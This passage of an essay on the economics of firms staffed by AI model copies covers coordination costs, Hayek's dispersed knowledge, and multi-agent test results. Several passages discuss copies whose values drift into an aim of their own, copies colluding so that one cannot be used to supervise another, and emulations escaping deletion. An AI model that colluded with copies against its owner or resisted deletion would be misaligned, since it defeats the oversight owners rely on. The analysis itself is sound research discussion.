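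This problem still requires a manager who cares about their career. A firm of copies would avoid it, but a firm that put a well-meaning AI in charge of human managers would not. The claim that AI removes the obstacle to selective intervention is therefore strongest for firms with no human staff, and much weaker for the mixed firms that would probably come first.

Hanson considered the same puzzle in *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, the source of the "divisions" model that Dai relies on. He imagined a dozen separate public companies, each with its own chief executive, board, investors and published accounts, and compared them with one large firm that has the same dozen units as divisions, run by the same people. The usual explanations for diseconomies of scale include the distortion of messages between layers of management and senior managers who feel threatened by large bonuses for their juniors.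 Hanson found these explanations plausible, but thought it unclear why large firms found the problems so hard to overcome.

Williamson's four promises explain much of the difference between Hanson's two cases, and they concern conflicting interests, which supports Dai's use of the model. Shah raised a difficulty unrelated to interests. Divisions of a merged firm survive or fail together, so the firm loses some of what it could learn from seeing which ones survive as separate companies. Dai replied that each division could keep its own profit and loss account and the firm could close those that lost money, although their value to the other divisions might be hard to judge. Shah had imagined each division becoming the only supplier in its field, with no replacement, but he guessed that the effect was small.

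Crémer also describes the puzzle in reverse. If two firms would gain from merging, they could instead sign a contract to behave as if they had merged, and then they would have no reason to merge. Among people, both this contract and selective intervention fail because neither side can bind itself completely. If AI agents could make reliable promises, both might work. Two separate firms could then do everything a merged firm could, and vice versa, so something other than better cooperation would have to determine the size of firms.

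### Groups of copies that sacrifice themselves

So far the copies' shared aim has been an assumption. The most developed argument that groups of copies would come to share aims is about whole brain emulations, software that would reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

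Shulman starts from the observation that people work best when rested and undistracted. The owner of an emulation could save its state at such a moment, start a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also test teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the most successful copies and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape, whereas members of a superorganism would consent to being deleted.

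Selection would favor emulations willing to sacrifice themselves. If emulations are cheap to copy, their number grows until their wages barely cover the cost of the hardware they run on. A family of copies with even a modest productivity advantage can then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that refuse to sacrifice themselves can no longer afford to run. Superorganisms could also keep their wages up, without help from patent law, by not making too many copies of themselves.

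Only part of this applies to an AI-staffed firm. Developers already start and stop copies of AI models for single tasks without needing the copies to be self-sacrificing. The more useful parts of Shulman's account are his claim that copies with the same motives could trust each other without laws or contracts, and his proposals for keeping those motives the same.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson thought Shulman was assuming that a mind's values are like a small file, which costs no more to install everywhere than to vary from place to place. Hanson doubted that values are so easy to separate from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive. He saw the same pattern in biology and in human organisations, where loyalty is strong within a single body,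 a team or a firm but much weaker across a species or a nation.

In the remark about identical values that had left Dai in doubt, he also questioned how much shared values achieve. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains that Shulman described. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and stop running when it can no longer cover its costs. A society with several families of emulations would need property rights to prevent theft between families, and applying them within each family would cost little more.

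Hanson expected the methods for keeping copies loyal to have drawbacks. A group that allows only short-lived copies of a single original loses the adaptations that longer-lived copies would develop, and these may not be easy to merge into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Because evolution and culture have long shaped human minds for loyal teams, he also suspected that pushing them further in that direction would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

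He did concede that training has a natural efficient scale, at which copies of one intensely trained emulation would do all the work in some range of tasks, and that these copies would coordinate a bit better as a result. But he saw no reason for that to lead to much more coordination on larger scales. He thought Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's.

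Some of these objections depend on the human origin of emulations. An AI model has no evolved balance between loyalty and agility to upset, although training for one quality may still damage another. The point about contracts is a stronger objection to a giant AI-staffed firm, because if copies can cooperate through trade almost as well as through a shared aim, an economy of small firms would do almost as well as one giant firm. Hanson's doubt about whether values stay fixed while skills change applies to any AI that learns.

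### The same values can still conflict

Two copies can have identical values and still be rivals. Suppose each wants to keep running, but there is only enough computing power for one. Both would say "I want to keep running", but "I" refers to a different copy in each case. If both instead want the firm to make as much profit as possible, they can agree on which of them should stop. A reader commenting on *Shulman On Superorgs* similarly argued that emulations that all put the individual first would gain little from sharing that value.

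Shulman's most extreme example depends on whether the members of a group care about their own survival. He imagined a war in which one side could destroy the other with a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. People who care about themselves would face a 90 per cent chance of death, but for a superorganism that can replace the lost copies, the retaliation would be no worse than the deletions of an ordinary day.

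Shulman thought that some people already hold views that would make them suitable members. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. That question is about a person's own future, and people may feel differently about a "copy-sibling", another copy made from the same original. Shulman answers that an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would still want those copies to care about each other. If A makes B and C and values them equally, A gets more of what it wants when B and C cooperate than when they compete.

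The argument works for a mind that chooses how to shape its own successors. In an AI-staffed firm, however, the developer's training would shape the copies, and ordinary business practice could give them conflicting interests. A firm that trained each copy on the results of its own division might teach it to favour that division, much as a bonus does with a human manager. The copy would then resemble the manager in Garicano and Rayo's example, who buys parts to suit himself. Training on the whole firm's results would avoid this, but a single copy's work has so little effect on a large firm's profit that it would be hard to tell which behaviour to reward.

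### How copies drift apart

Copies that start with the same aim may not keep it. Shulman proposes replacing each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state, before its experiences can change its values. This also erases what the copy has learned. A copy that needs three months to understand a customer's business never will if the firm resets it every week. The firm could save a new state after the three months and make its copies from that, but it would need a different saved state for each customer, and the copy's values could change during the three months before each one is saved.

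Today's AI systems partly avoid the dilemma because they keep what they learn in written notes, while the underlying model stays the same. Continual learning would change the model itself, and changing the model is the most direct way to change a copy's aims.

Dai thought that this problem would affect emulations more than AGI. If a group gives each job to the human emulation best at it, it ends up with many people who have different values and must coordinate. An AGI, he wrote, could specialise in some area and "probably still maintain value alignment" with the whole. He gave no evidence for this, and current models give some reason for caution, because training a model on new skills can make it lose some of what it already knew. Its dispositions might survive such training better or worse than its knowledge does.

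Specialisation also makes drift harder to detect. Shulman proposed testing emulations exhaustively, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of their software. For a million identical copies, one thorough test would cover them all. If they specialise into a thousand kinds, the firm needs a thousand tests, and if every copy keeps learning on its own, the firm needs a million. The cost of checking loyalty would then rise in step with the workforce, as it does in firms of people, although software would probably make each check much cheaper.

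A little drift may not matter much. In Williamson's model, it would make *a* slightly less than 1, and a firm that lost only 1 per cent at each layer could still grow beyond any practical limit. But the model treats these losses as random waste. If many copies drifted in the same direction, they would be pursuing an aim of their own, and the firm could lose far more than it would from the same amount of random error.

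### Loyalty to each other and loyalty to the owner

Copies could cooperate perfectly with each other and still not do what the owner wants. Shulman noted that a government staffed by copies with stable, matching values could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. Dai avoids the difficulty by assuming that every worker is intent-aligned to the chief executive. A developer could achieve either this alignment or agreement among the copies without achieving the other.

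A model by Jean Tirole, which Mookherjee describes, shows why owners of ordinary firms worry about collusion among staff. A worker knows whether conditions are good or bad, and the owner does not. In good conditions, the owner has to pay the worker a bonus to stop him from slacking and blaming bad conditions. She hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof that conditions are good. With that proof, she would not need to pay the bonus, but the worker can offer the supervisor a share of it to hide the proof. Her best response is to reward the supervisor for handing over the proof and to make the bonus smaller, so that the worker has less to offer.

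The owner's remedy works because she can appeal to the supervisor's private interest. If the supervisor and the worker were copies that shared an aim different from the owner's, the worker would not need to offer a bribe, and a reward would give the supervisor no reason to report the truth unless the money served that aim. Staffing the firm with copies would save it incentive costs, but it would also take away the owner's usual means of getting one member of staff to watch another. She could use a different AI model as the supervisor, but that would bring back some of the differences between staff that the firm of copies was supposed to remove.

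## Dispersed knowledge and the capacity of a central decision-maker

Even if all the AI copies in a firm had the same goals, what each one learned would still have to reach whoever makes the firm's decisions. One of the most influential arguments in economics is that no central authority can fully solve this problem.

### Knowledge of time and place

Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that his fellow economists had misunderstood the problem an economy has to solve. If one mind knew what everybody wanted and what resources were available, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But these facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" that separate people hold.

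Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. He was concerned with knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, such as where to find an idle machine or surplus stock to cover a shortage. A shipper can make a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Such knowledge soon goes out of date, and it is often useful only if the person who has it makes or helps make the decision.

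A central planner would have to work from statistics, which combine items that differ in location and quality, even though those differences may determine what to do with a particular item. The facts also keep changing. Managers work constantly to stop costs from rising, and goods keep flowing because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver. Hayek concluded that decisions must rest with the "man on the spot", who also needs some information about the wider economy, which prices can provide. For example, when tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it costs more.

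Hayek was arguing against central planning of a whole economy, but he described monopoly as a halfway house between central planning and competition. A firm that ran most of an economy would be closer to central planning than an ordinary monopoly is.

However, his argument concerns who should make decisions, and a very large firm can leave many of them to its staff on the spot. This is difficult for firms staffed by people. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) recounts the economists Jensen and Meckling's view that authority should sit with whoever has the specific knowledge, because such knowledge is hard to transfer, but that delegating authority creates problems of control. A firm staffed by copies that share its owner's aim would have few of those problems, so it could delegate much more freely. Dispersed knowledge would still be a difficulty for decisions that affect one another, because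 the firm gains from its size only if somebody coordinates them.

### Who should own the cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, built a formal model of this trade-off between local knowledge and coordination, based on Grossman and Hart's property rights theory. One of its examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Either headquarters or the manager could own each café's premises and ovens. The model has three stages:

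1. The parties agree on who will own the cafés.
2. Each party invests time or money at its own expense. A manager might learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat and find good suppliers. No contract can specify this work in advance.
3. The cafés earn money, and the parties divide it.

The division depends on what each party could earn without the others. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. Each party's share is the average of what it would add by joining the business, across the six possible orders in which the three parties could join one at a time. The managers can work together only through headquarters, so in the three orders where a manager joins before headquarters, she adds only what she can earn alone, which is nothing unless she owns her café.

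Owning the café gives her more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she keeps more of what that knowledge earns. Nobody in the model keeps the full value of their effort, so everyone invests too little. The best form of ownership is the one that reduces this underinvestment the most.

The comparison depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which the value of extra investment rises when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of a manager's extra investment that she could obtain without headquarters. If her extra investment would add $10 with headquarters and $2 without it, α is 0.2.

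Central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

*λ > 1 + 3α*

The 3 appears because a manager joins before headquarters in three of the six orders, but joins after headquarters and before the other manager in only one. With α at 0.2, λ must exceed 1.6. If a manager can achieve nothing alone, any coordination gain is enough. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so the condition only has to ensure that its ownership gives the managers more reason to invest too.

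Hayek's argument applies when each café also needs local knowledge that its manager cannot hand over. In the model, a café earns nothing without that knowledge. Local ownership then produces more in total than ownership by headquarters, however large λ is. It strengthens each manager's incentive to invest by *v*/2, where *v* is what an extra unit of her investment would earn if she worked alone in her own café. Headquarters' incentive stays the same. When it bargains with one manager, owning the other café doesn't help, because it lacks the knowledge to run that café.

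### Making local knowledge transferable

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make much of this knowledge transferable. AI can turn paper archives into searchable records and learn tacit knowledge from transcripts, eye movements and other recordings of skilled people at work. It can also find patterns that no person would have noticed, for example in financial fraud. Once headquarters can acquire a manager's knowledge along with her café, the condition *λ > 1 + 3α* applies again.

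Retailers began moving decisions to the centre long before today's AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasise and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop stocked. These cases show that a headquarters can make good use of sales records from many similar shops. They are weaker evidence that it can make good use of less easily recorded knowledge, such as a shop manager's sense of why a regular customer has stopped coming.

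Companies also have to find their knowledge before an AI can use it. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (2026), a position paper on decision-making in manufacturing, describes this knowledge as scattered across software systems, documents and tacit expertise, in forms traditionally meant for people.

Transferable knowledge makes central ownership possible, but not always better. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson, 2025), a set of slides for a workshop talk on the model, uses a simpler version with one headquarters and one entrepreneur. If the entrepreneur's knowledge can be transferred, the best owner depends on whose investment adds more value.

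Knowledge can also move from the centre to local units. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the chapter, Goldfarb observes that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, for example in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many local decisions. AI could give a single restaurant the demand forecasts and stock control that once required a large company. In the model, this would raise α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the coordination gain needed to guarantee that central ownership wins would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow this way but still expect centralisation where decisions depend heavily on one another.

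### How much headquarters can process

Even if every manager could send all her knowledge to headquarters, somebody there would have to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* cafés, of which headquarters can process only *K*. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to win when

*λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)]*

The table shows the result for an α of 0.2.

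| Cafés (*N*) | Cafés headquarters can process (*K*) | Central ownership is certain to win if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 12 |
| 100 | 50 | about 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | about 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 12 |

If λ were 12, coordination would make extra investment twelve times as valuable, which is hard to imagine for cafés, but a λ of 1.2 requires a gain of only 20 per cent.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it leaves out the extra reason headquarters has to invest when it owns everything. When headquarters can process 10 of the 100 cafés and λ is 5, central ownership can still be better than ownership by the managers if headquarters' investments are valuable enough, perhaps because it is developing an ordering system for every café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real firm, so their model predicts the direction in which AI shifts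 ownership but not the size of the shift.

As a firm grows, its headquarters' capacity has to keep pace. A headquarters that can handle 100 cafés is in a strong position when the chain has 100. If the chain grows to 1,000 and capacity stays the same, the required λ rises from 1.2 back to 12.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons to expect a central decision-maker's capacity to grow. Some estimates put conscious human reasoning as low as 60 bits per second. The AI models they describe can process between 200,000 and 1 million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, which is hundreds of pages to a couple of thousand. Models can also look up facts in external databases, and better software lets them work faster.

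A central decision-maker may receive more knowledge than it can absorb. Imas and colleagues note that copies of one model can pass each other their complete working state, including everything in their context windows (the text a model can consider at once), without summarizing it. But if 100 copies in 100 cafés each sent a full window to headquarters, a single copy there could read only one at a time. It would have to search them selectively, rely on summaries, or share the reading with other copies.

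The model also assumes that each café takes a fixed amount of work to process, although some of that work is understanding how the cafés affect each other. *Marginal Revolution's Austrian economics and AI scaling* describes a tradition, including Hayek, that sees knowledge as how the parts of a system fit together, which no simple scale can measure. A chain of 100 cafés has 4,950 pairs that might affect each other, and a chain of 1,000 has 499,500, so a headquarters that had to examine every pair would need about a hundred times the capacity to run a chain ten times the size. It might not need to examine them all, though. Hayek pointed out that even a single mind with all the facts would save effort by giving each resource a numerical value and making most adjustments by comparing those values.

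Another assumption makes limited capacity look more damaging than it might be. When the model works out what a manager and headquarters could earn together, it counts nothing for a café that headquarters owns but cannot process. A real headquarters might let the manager run that café much as she would if she owned it. The chapter does not work out this case, but the same algebra then gives

*λ > 1 + (N/K) × α(N+1)/(N−1)*

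With 100 cafés, an α of 0.2 and the capacity to process 10, the value of λ above which central ownership is certain to do better falls from about 12 to about 3. This is another case of selective intervention, which copies with a shared aim are better placed than people to make work.

### If the managers are copies

In the model, the only advantage of local ownership comes from managers' incentives. A manager who owns her café keeps more of the reward for learning about her neighbourhood, so she learns more. If she were an AI copy that worked just as hard whoever owned the café, that advantage would disappear. This is an inference from the model, not a result in the chapter.

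The inference also removes much of the model's case for central ownership. Under either arrangement, all the parties work together once the cafés are running and use everything they own, so ownership affects the total they produce only by changing how much they invest beforehand. If the copies at headquarters and in the cafés all invested the right amount under either arrangement, the total would be the same. The model would then give an AI-staffed firm no reason to break itself up and independent AI-staffed cafés no reason to merge.

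Hayek's own argument does not depend on incentives in this way. A perfectly loyal headquarters would still order the wrong bread if it did not know about Friday's school fair. The model leaves out such mistakes because, in it, local knowledge always contributes to production and the only thing that varies is who gets paid for it. For an AI-staffed firm, the more important question is how much worse decisions become when the copy making them knows less than the copy on site.

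Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that incentives may still matter among machines. Contracts between AI agents would also leave some situations uncovered, so separate agents might need residual control rights to act when something unexpected happened. This argument is convincing for agents that serve different owners. But copies in one firm would need permission to act, which the firm could give without giving up any ownership.

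### Reasons to keep some decisions local

Some knowledge may be impossible to codify. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention skills such as folding laundry, throwing a curve ball and reading slight changes in a person's face or voice. They consider the difficulty of codifying such skills a weak objection in the long run, because they assume AI that can do all human cognitive work. For an AI-staffed firm, the question is whether one copy can pass on what it has learned to another. A robot that has adjusted its grip to a worn machine may be unable to describe the adjustment, and its exact settings may be useless to a robot working on a different machine.

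The AI company Thinking Machines has made a similar argument about AI. According to a Wall Street Journal report that DBx (2026) quotes on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, the company wrote that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and that a centralised intelligence would face the same difficulty.

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI cannot make central planning work for a country or for a firm. He distinguishes information, which already exists and which AI handles well, from contextual knowledge, which arises only when people act and interact in a particular setting. He treats AI as something outside the market that calculates in advance. This fits a planning program working from old records better than a firm whose AI copies bargain with suppliers and serve customers. Those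 copies would act in the market and could learn from what happened. But what they learned would at first be spread among them, so Davidson's distinction still gives the firm a reason to leave many decisions to them.

AI models can also fail in rare cases, because they learn common patterns from large amounts of past data and rare cases provide few examples. Unusual customer tastes, for instance, are hard to predict from what most customers like. People often need fewer examples, as when a toddler recognises elephants after seeing a couple of pictures. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this human advantage to shrink as AI learns from fewer examples. A large firm may also handle rare cases better than a small one because it sees more of them. An equipment fault that happens once in ten years at each café will occur about ten times a year across a chain of 100, giving the chain many more chances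 to learn how to deal with it. This helps only if the lesson is passed on to the AI copy that meets the fault next, and it does not help with events that happen only once.

Signal delay is a physical limit that better AI cannot remove. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the examples of trading programs that run close to an exchange and military drones that have to react within milliseconds. They put the round-trip delay for messages between Earth and Mars at 4.3 to 21 minutes, but those figures fit a one-way journey, so a rover would wait about twice as long for an answer. On Earth, a signal in an optical cable takes about a fifth of a second to go halfway round the world and back. A distant decision-maker could order flour with that delay, but would react too slowly to catch a falling cup. Faster AI would make the delay matter more, because a copy that thought a hundred times as fast as a person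 could do twenty seconds' worth of human thinking in that fifth of a second.

Delay is therefore a good reason to make decisions locally, but a firm can do that without splitting into separate firms. A trading firm can place a copy of its AI beside every exchange, and a space company can put one in every rover. However, these copies must sometimes act without knowing what the others are doing.

AI could also make planning harder. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that machines may multiply the situations a firm has to consider, so that its capacity grows only as fast as the complexity it faces. Suppose AI lets headquarters process 100 things instead of 10, but rivals' AI agents change prices and products so often that it has to follow 1,000 things instead of 100. In the model, the λ that guarantees a win for central ownership would still be about 12. This is a more serious obstacle to unlimited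 growth than signal delay, because it could leave even a very capable headquarters relatively short of capacity.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local decisions to have an advantage in periods of turbulence and innovation. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, gives the Soviet Union as an example. Its planners could manage standardised operations but struggled when technology was uncertain, because they had no benchmarks for monitoring factories and punishing slackers. AI copies that did not slack would remove part of that problem, but their firm would still need to tell whether a poor result came from bad technology or bad luck.

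Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that transformative AI would centralise decisions significantly, though perhaps not steadily, and that the exceptions would cover a shrinking share of the economy. They say this depends on machines transmitting and processing information far faster than they do now. Law and people's preference for human judgement could still keep some decisions dispersed, even where central control would be more efficient.

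### Acemoglu's case against central control

Acemoglu (2023), an economist at MIT, agrees that AI forces economists to reconsider Hayek but rejects AI-enabled central planning. His article, also published in Diplomatic Courier as *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, argues that a central authority would be dangerous even if AI let it collect and process all the information that markets do. He calls that condition "a very big if". As an example of the danger, he cites the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin, he writes, had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible.

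This argument is about whose interests central control would serve. It gives the public a reason to prevent a very large AI-staffed firm, but it does not show that such a firm would be inefficient. Better information could make a harmful firm more effective. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share some of the political worry, since they expect economic centralisation to concentrate political power. Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep information dispersed, because the companies leading AI development are in the business of centralising it. He therefore favours regulation to protect decentralisation.

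Acemoglu's other objection bears directly on efficiency. He reads Hayek as concerned with creating information as much as with using it, and argues that even an all-powerful language model could not handle knowledge that cannot enter into statistics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have a good answer for part of that knowledge. Hayek complained that statistics lump unlike things together, and a company that records every sale in every shop no longer has to group them that way.

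Their answer works less well for facts that do not exist yet. A café has to open an hour earlier to find out how many people would buy breakfast then, because no record contains the answer. This does not rule out a large AI-staffed firm, since headquarters could order the trial or let the local copies choose their own. But the firm would still have to run trials rather than calculate the results, and each trial would take as long as customers take to respond.

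In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model another way AI could affect the creation of knowledge. In their model, a person who works to understand their own circumstances also adds a little to shared general knowledge. AI agents that give advice about those circumstances replace some of that effort, and so can weaken one source of shared knowledge. An AI-staffed firm could avoid this loss if its copies kept investigating local conditions and recorded their findings in a form other copies could use.

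## The cost of coordinating and merging many copies

Copies with no conflicts of interest would still have to keep one another informed. Rohin Shah objected that this could take a lot of resources, because a large firm's plans may be too complex to explain easily even to loyal staff. He also pointed out to Dai that parts of a firm may differ in what they are good at. Dai thought that moving information between copies would be a much smaller problem than the dishonesty that comes from conflicting interests, but neither gave an estimate.

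### Links, layers and delay

A million copies form about 500 billion pairs. If every copy had to talk to every other, doubling the firm's size would quadruple the conversations, and as the firm grew they would soon use up all its computing power. A central hub needs only a million links, one to each copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the same comparison in their case for central coordination, although they count each direction separately and so get twice as many links between copies.

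However, all million links end at the hub, so if a copy there took a minute to read each report, it would need almost two years to read them all. The firm can avoid this queue by combining reports in pairs. In the first minute, half a million copies each read one other copy's report and merge it with their own. In the next minute, a quarter of a million copies do the same with the merged reports. After 20 rounds a single report covers every copy, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The copies do as much reading in total as the hub would have, but they finish in 20 minutes.

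The economist Roy Radner worked out the general case in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993). He treated managers as processors, each of which can add one item to a running total in one unit of time. If *N* items are divided evenly among *P* processors, the fastest arrangement takes

*delay = N/P + log₂P*

with the last term rounded up. Each processor first adds up its own share, and the processors then combine their totals in pairs. For a million items, the formula gives:

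| Processors | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 114 |
| 500,000 | 21 |

Doubling both the firm and the number of processors adds only one step. The cost per copy also barely changes, because each new copy adds about one more report to read, whatever the firm's size. In the cost formula from the start of this report, this kind of coordination would add to *v*, the fixed cost of each unit, and leave *k* close to zero.

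This works only if a combined report is no longer than each of the reports that went into it. A firm can add up its sales this way, or find the cheapest of a million offers. But if nobody can leave anything out, the reports double in length every round, and the last reader receives half a million pages. Railway timetables are even harder to combine. Two regional timetables may each work well but clash where the lines meet, so the copy that combines them may have to send both back. The large, complex plans that Shah remembered are probably closer to timetables than to sales totals.

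Some work also has steps that must follow one another. If 5 per cent of a project must be done in sequence, even a million copies cannot finish it more than 20 times faster than one copy, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. It limits how fast a firm can complete one project, but not how many projects it can run at once.

Radner's processors are interchangeable. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont, in *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994), added the benefit of specialising. A worker who often handles one kind of information gets faster at it, but someone else has to spend time reading the specialist's reports. The best structure depends on which effect is larger. In Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up to experts. If each layer solves 90 per cent of the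 problems that reach it, 1,000 out of a million get past the third layer. When communication takes less time, workers learn less and ask more.

In both models, hierarchy is less useful when the staff are copies, because every copy starts with the same expertise. It becomes more useful again if copies learn different things at work, or if the firm uses a small, cheap AI model for routine jobs and an expensive one for hard questions.

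### What merging would require

Instead of sending reports, the copies could try to become more like one mind. In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo expected a person with a brain twice the normal size to be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of one mind develop together and fit closely. A group, however, is easier to reorganise. Patel's proposal to reabsorb what copies learn is an attempt to get both advantages, and there are several ways to try it.

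Copies can already share what they know through written summaries, but information is lost each time a copy shortens them. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) measured this loss in simulations with 100 and 500 agents. In an existing system whose agents repeatedly compressed what they knew, the larger group scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on realism (82.0 against 81.8 per cent), while a measure of how much the agents differed fell from 43.2 to 33.3 per cent. A new design that kept the agents' states more distinct gained 2.4 points in realism. The design's developers ran the comparison themselves, but the result fits Hayek's complaint about statistics, since summarising tends to remove the local differences that made the reports worth collecting.

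A shared memory can keep the original records, but copies then have to find what they need, and they can interfere with each other. If two copies both read that the warehouse has one spare oven, each may promise it to a different customer. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 records of existing agent systems for one type of clash over shared data and found none. Those records mostly consist of conversations and the use of software tools, so they are weak evidence about a firm whose copies constantly update the same accounts. Databases can prevent such clashes by making one user wait for another, but coordinating copies this way slows their work.

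Copies can also use shared memory to find out whom to ask. *MonoScale* (2026) describes a team of ten agents that had every tool it needed to identify a structure in a picture from a scientific paper. The coordinating agent gave the task to a text search specialist, and the team failed. After a warm-up period in which the system recorded what each agent could do, the coordinating agent chose the image specialist and the team succeeded. This is a single illustrative case, but the problem is familiar in large companies, where employees often don't know which colleague has the answer.

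Copies could also send each other the internal numbers a model uses to represent what it has read. Ngo pointed out that AI agents could send each other data at any rate, whereas human language carries much less than human thought. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou et al., 2025) reported accuracy gains of up to 14.6 per cent and answers about four times as fast when agents passed on these internal states instead of text. The method suits identical copies best, because the same numbers mean the same thing to each of them. Copies that have since been trained separately would probably need some form of translation.

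Combining weights is the most ambitious method, because a copy would have the others' skills without reading anything. The experiments described earlier recovered most, but not all, of what a few specialists had learned. One reason is that training can change the same weight in opposite directions in different specialists. If it raises a weight by 0.2 in one and lowers it by 0.2 in another, averaging restores the original value, and the merged model may lose part of both skills. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav and colleagues, 2023) reduces this interference by discarding very small changes and then keeping, for each weight, only the changes in the dominant direction. The merged model still loses part of a skill when two specialists need opposite changes to the same weight.

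Specialists can interfere with one another even if nobody merges them. Ngo described how an agent that starts to learn a new skill may disrupt the others' work. If training rewards all the agents for their joint result, the learner gives up the skill because that result temporarily drops. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) found a related problem, that tuning each agent's instructions does not always improve the team. In a question-answering test with a central coordinator, tuning raised the score by 5 points for a team of two, but lowered it by 9 points for teams of four and eight and by 12 for a team of ten. Without the coordinator, tuning never lowered the score.

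Frequent merging would also add testing work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends retesting any agent after a software update, and warns that a new version of a model can change how a whole group of agents behaves. Merging every night would update every copy, so a firm following this advice would have to retest them all each time.

### Teams of agents in tests

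Present systems offer some evidence on how hard it is to coordinate agents that have no private interests. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,642 records of AI teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind most current agents.) The records come from seven systems, some of which imitate a company, such as ChatDev, where agents play a chief executive and a chief product officer. Six experts identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 of the records, and an AI model then labelled the full set. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent of tasks.

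Flaws in system design, such as agents repeating steps or not noticing that they had finished, accounted for 44.2 per cent of the failures. Poor checking of results accounted for 23.5 per cent. The remaining 32.3 per cent were breakdowns between agents. One of these was almost purely a failure to share information, since neither agent had anything to gain from the other's ignorance. A supervisor asked a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had access to instructions saying that the username was a phone number, but it reported only that the login had failed. The supervisor did not ask why, and they kept trying.

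Better organisation improved results even with the same model. In ChatDev, the product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised task success by 9.4 per cent, and adding a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 per cent. Cemri and colleagues suspect that more capable models alone will not remove all these failures, since organisations of capable people fail too. Their tests used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind those of 2026, so the failure rates are out of date.

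Their list of failures is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with problems developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 63 per cent of those problems were of types not on the list. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace and a central coordinator, which makes them more like one firm than like several firms trading. Three of the 14 types of failure (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation) do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. These three made up about a fifth of all the failures, so sharing a workspace has drawbacks as well as benefits.

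A high failure rate does not show that a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each arrangement had the same computing budget. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program combined their answers. Decentralised teams debated, centralised teams worked under a coordinator, and hybrid teams did both. The table shows how much extra text, in tokens, each kind of team needed to match a single agent's performance, and how its results differed from the single agent's on two of the task sets.

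| Team structure | Extra tokens | Financial analysis | Planning in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | +57% | −70.0% |
| Decentralised | 263% | +74.5% | −41.5% |
| Centralised | 285% | +80.8% | −50.3% |
| Hybrid | 515% | +73.1% | −39.1% |

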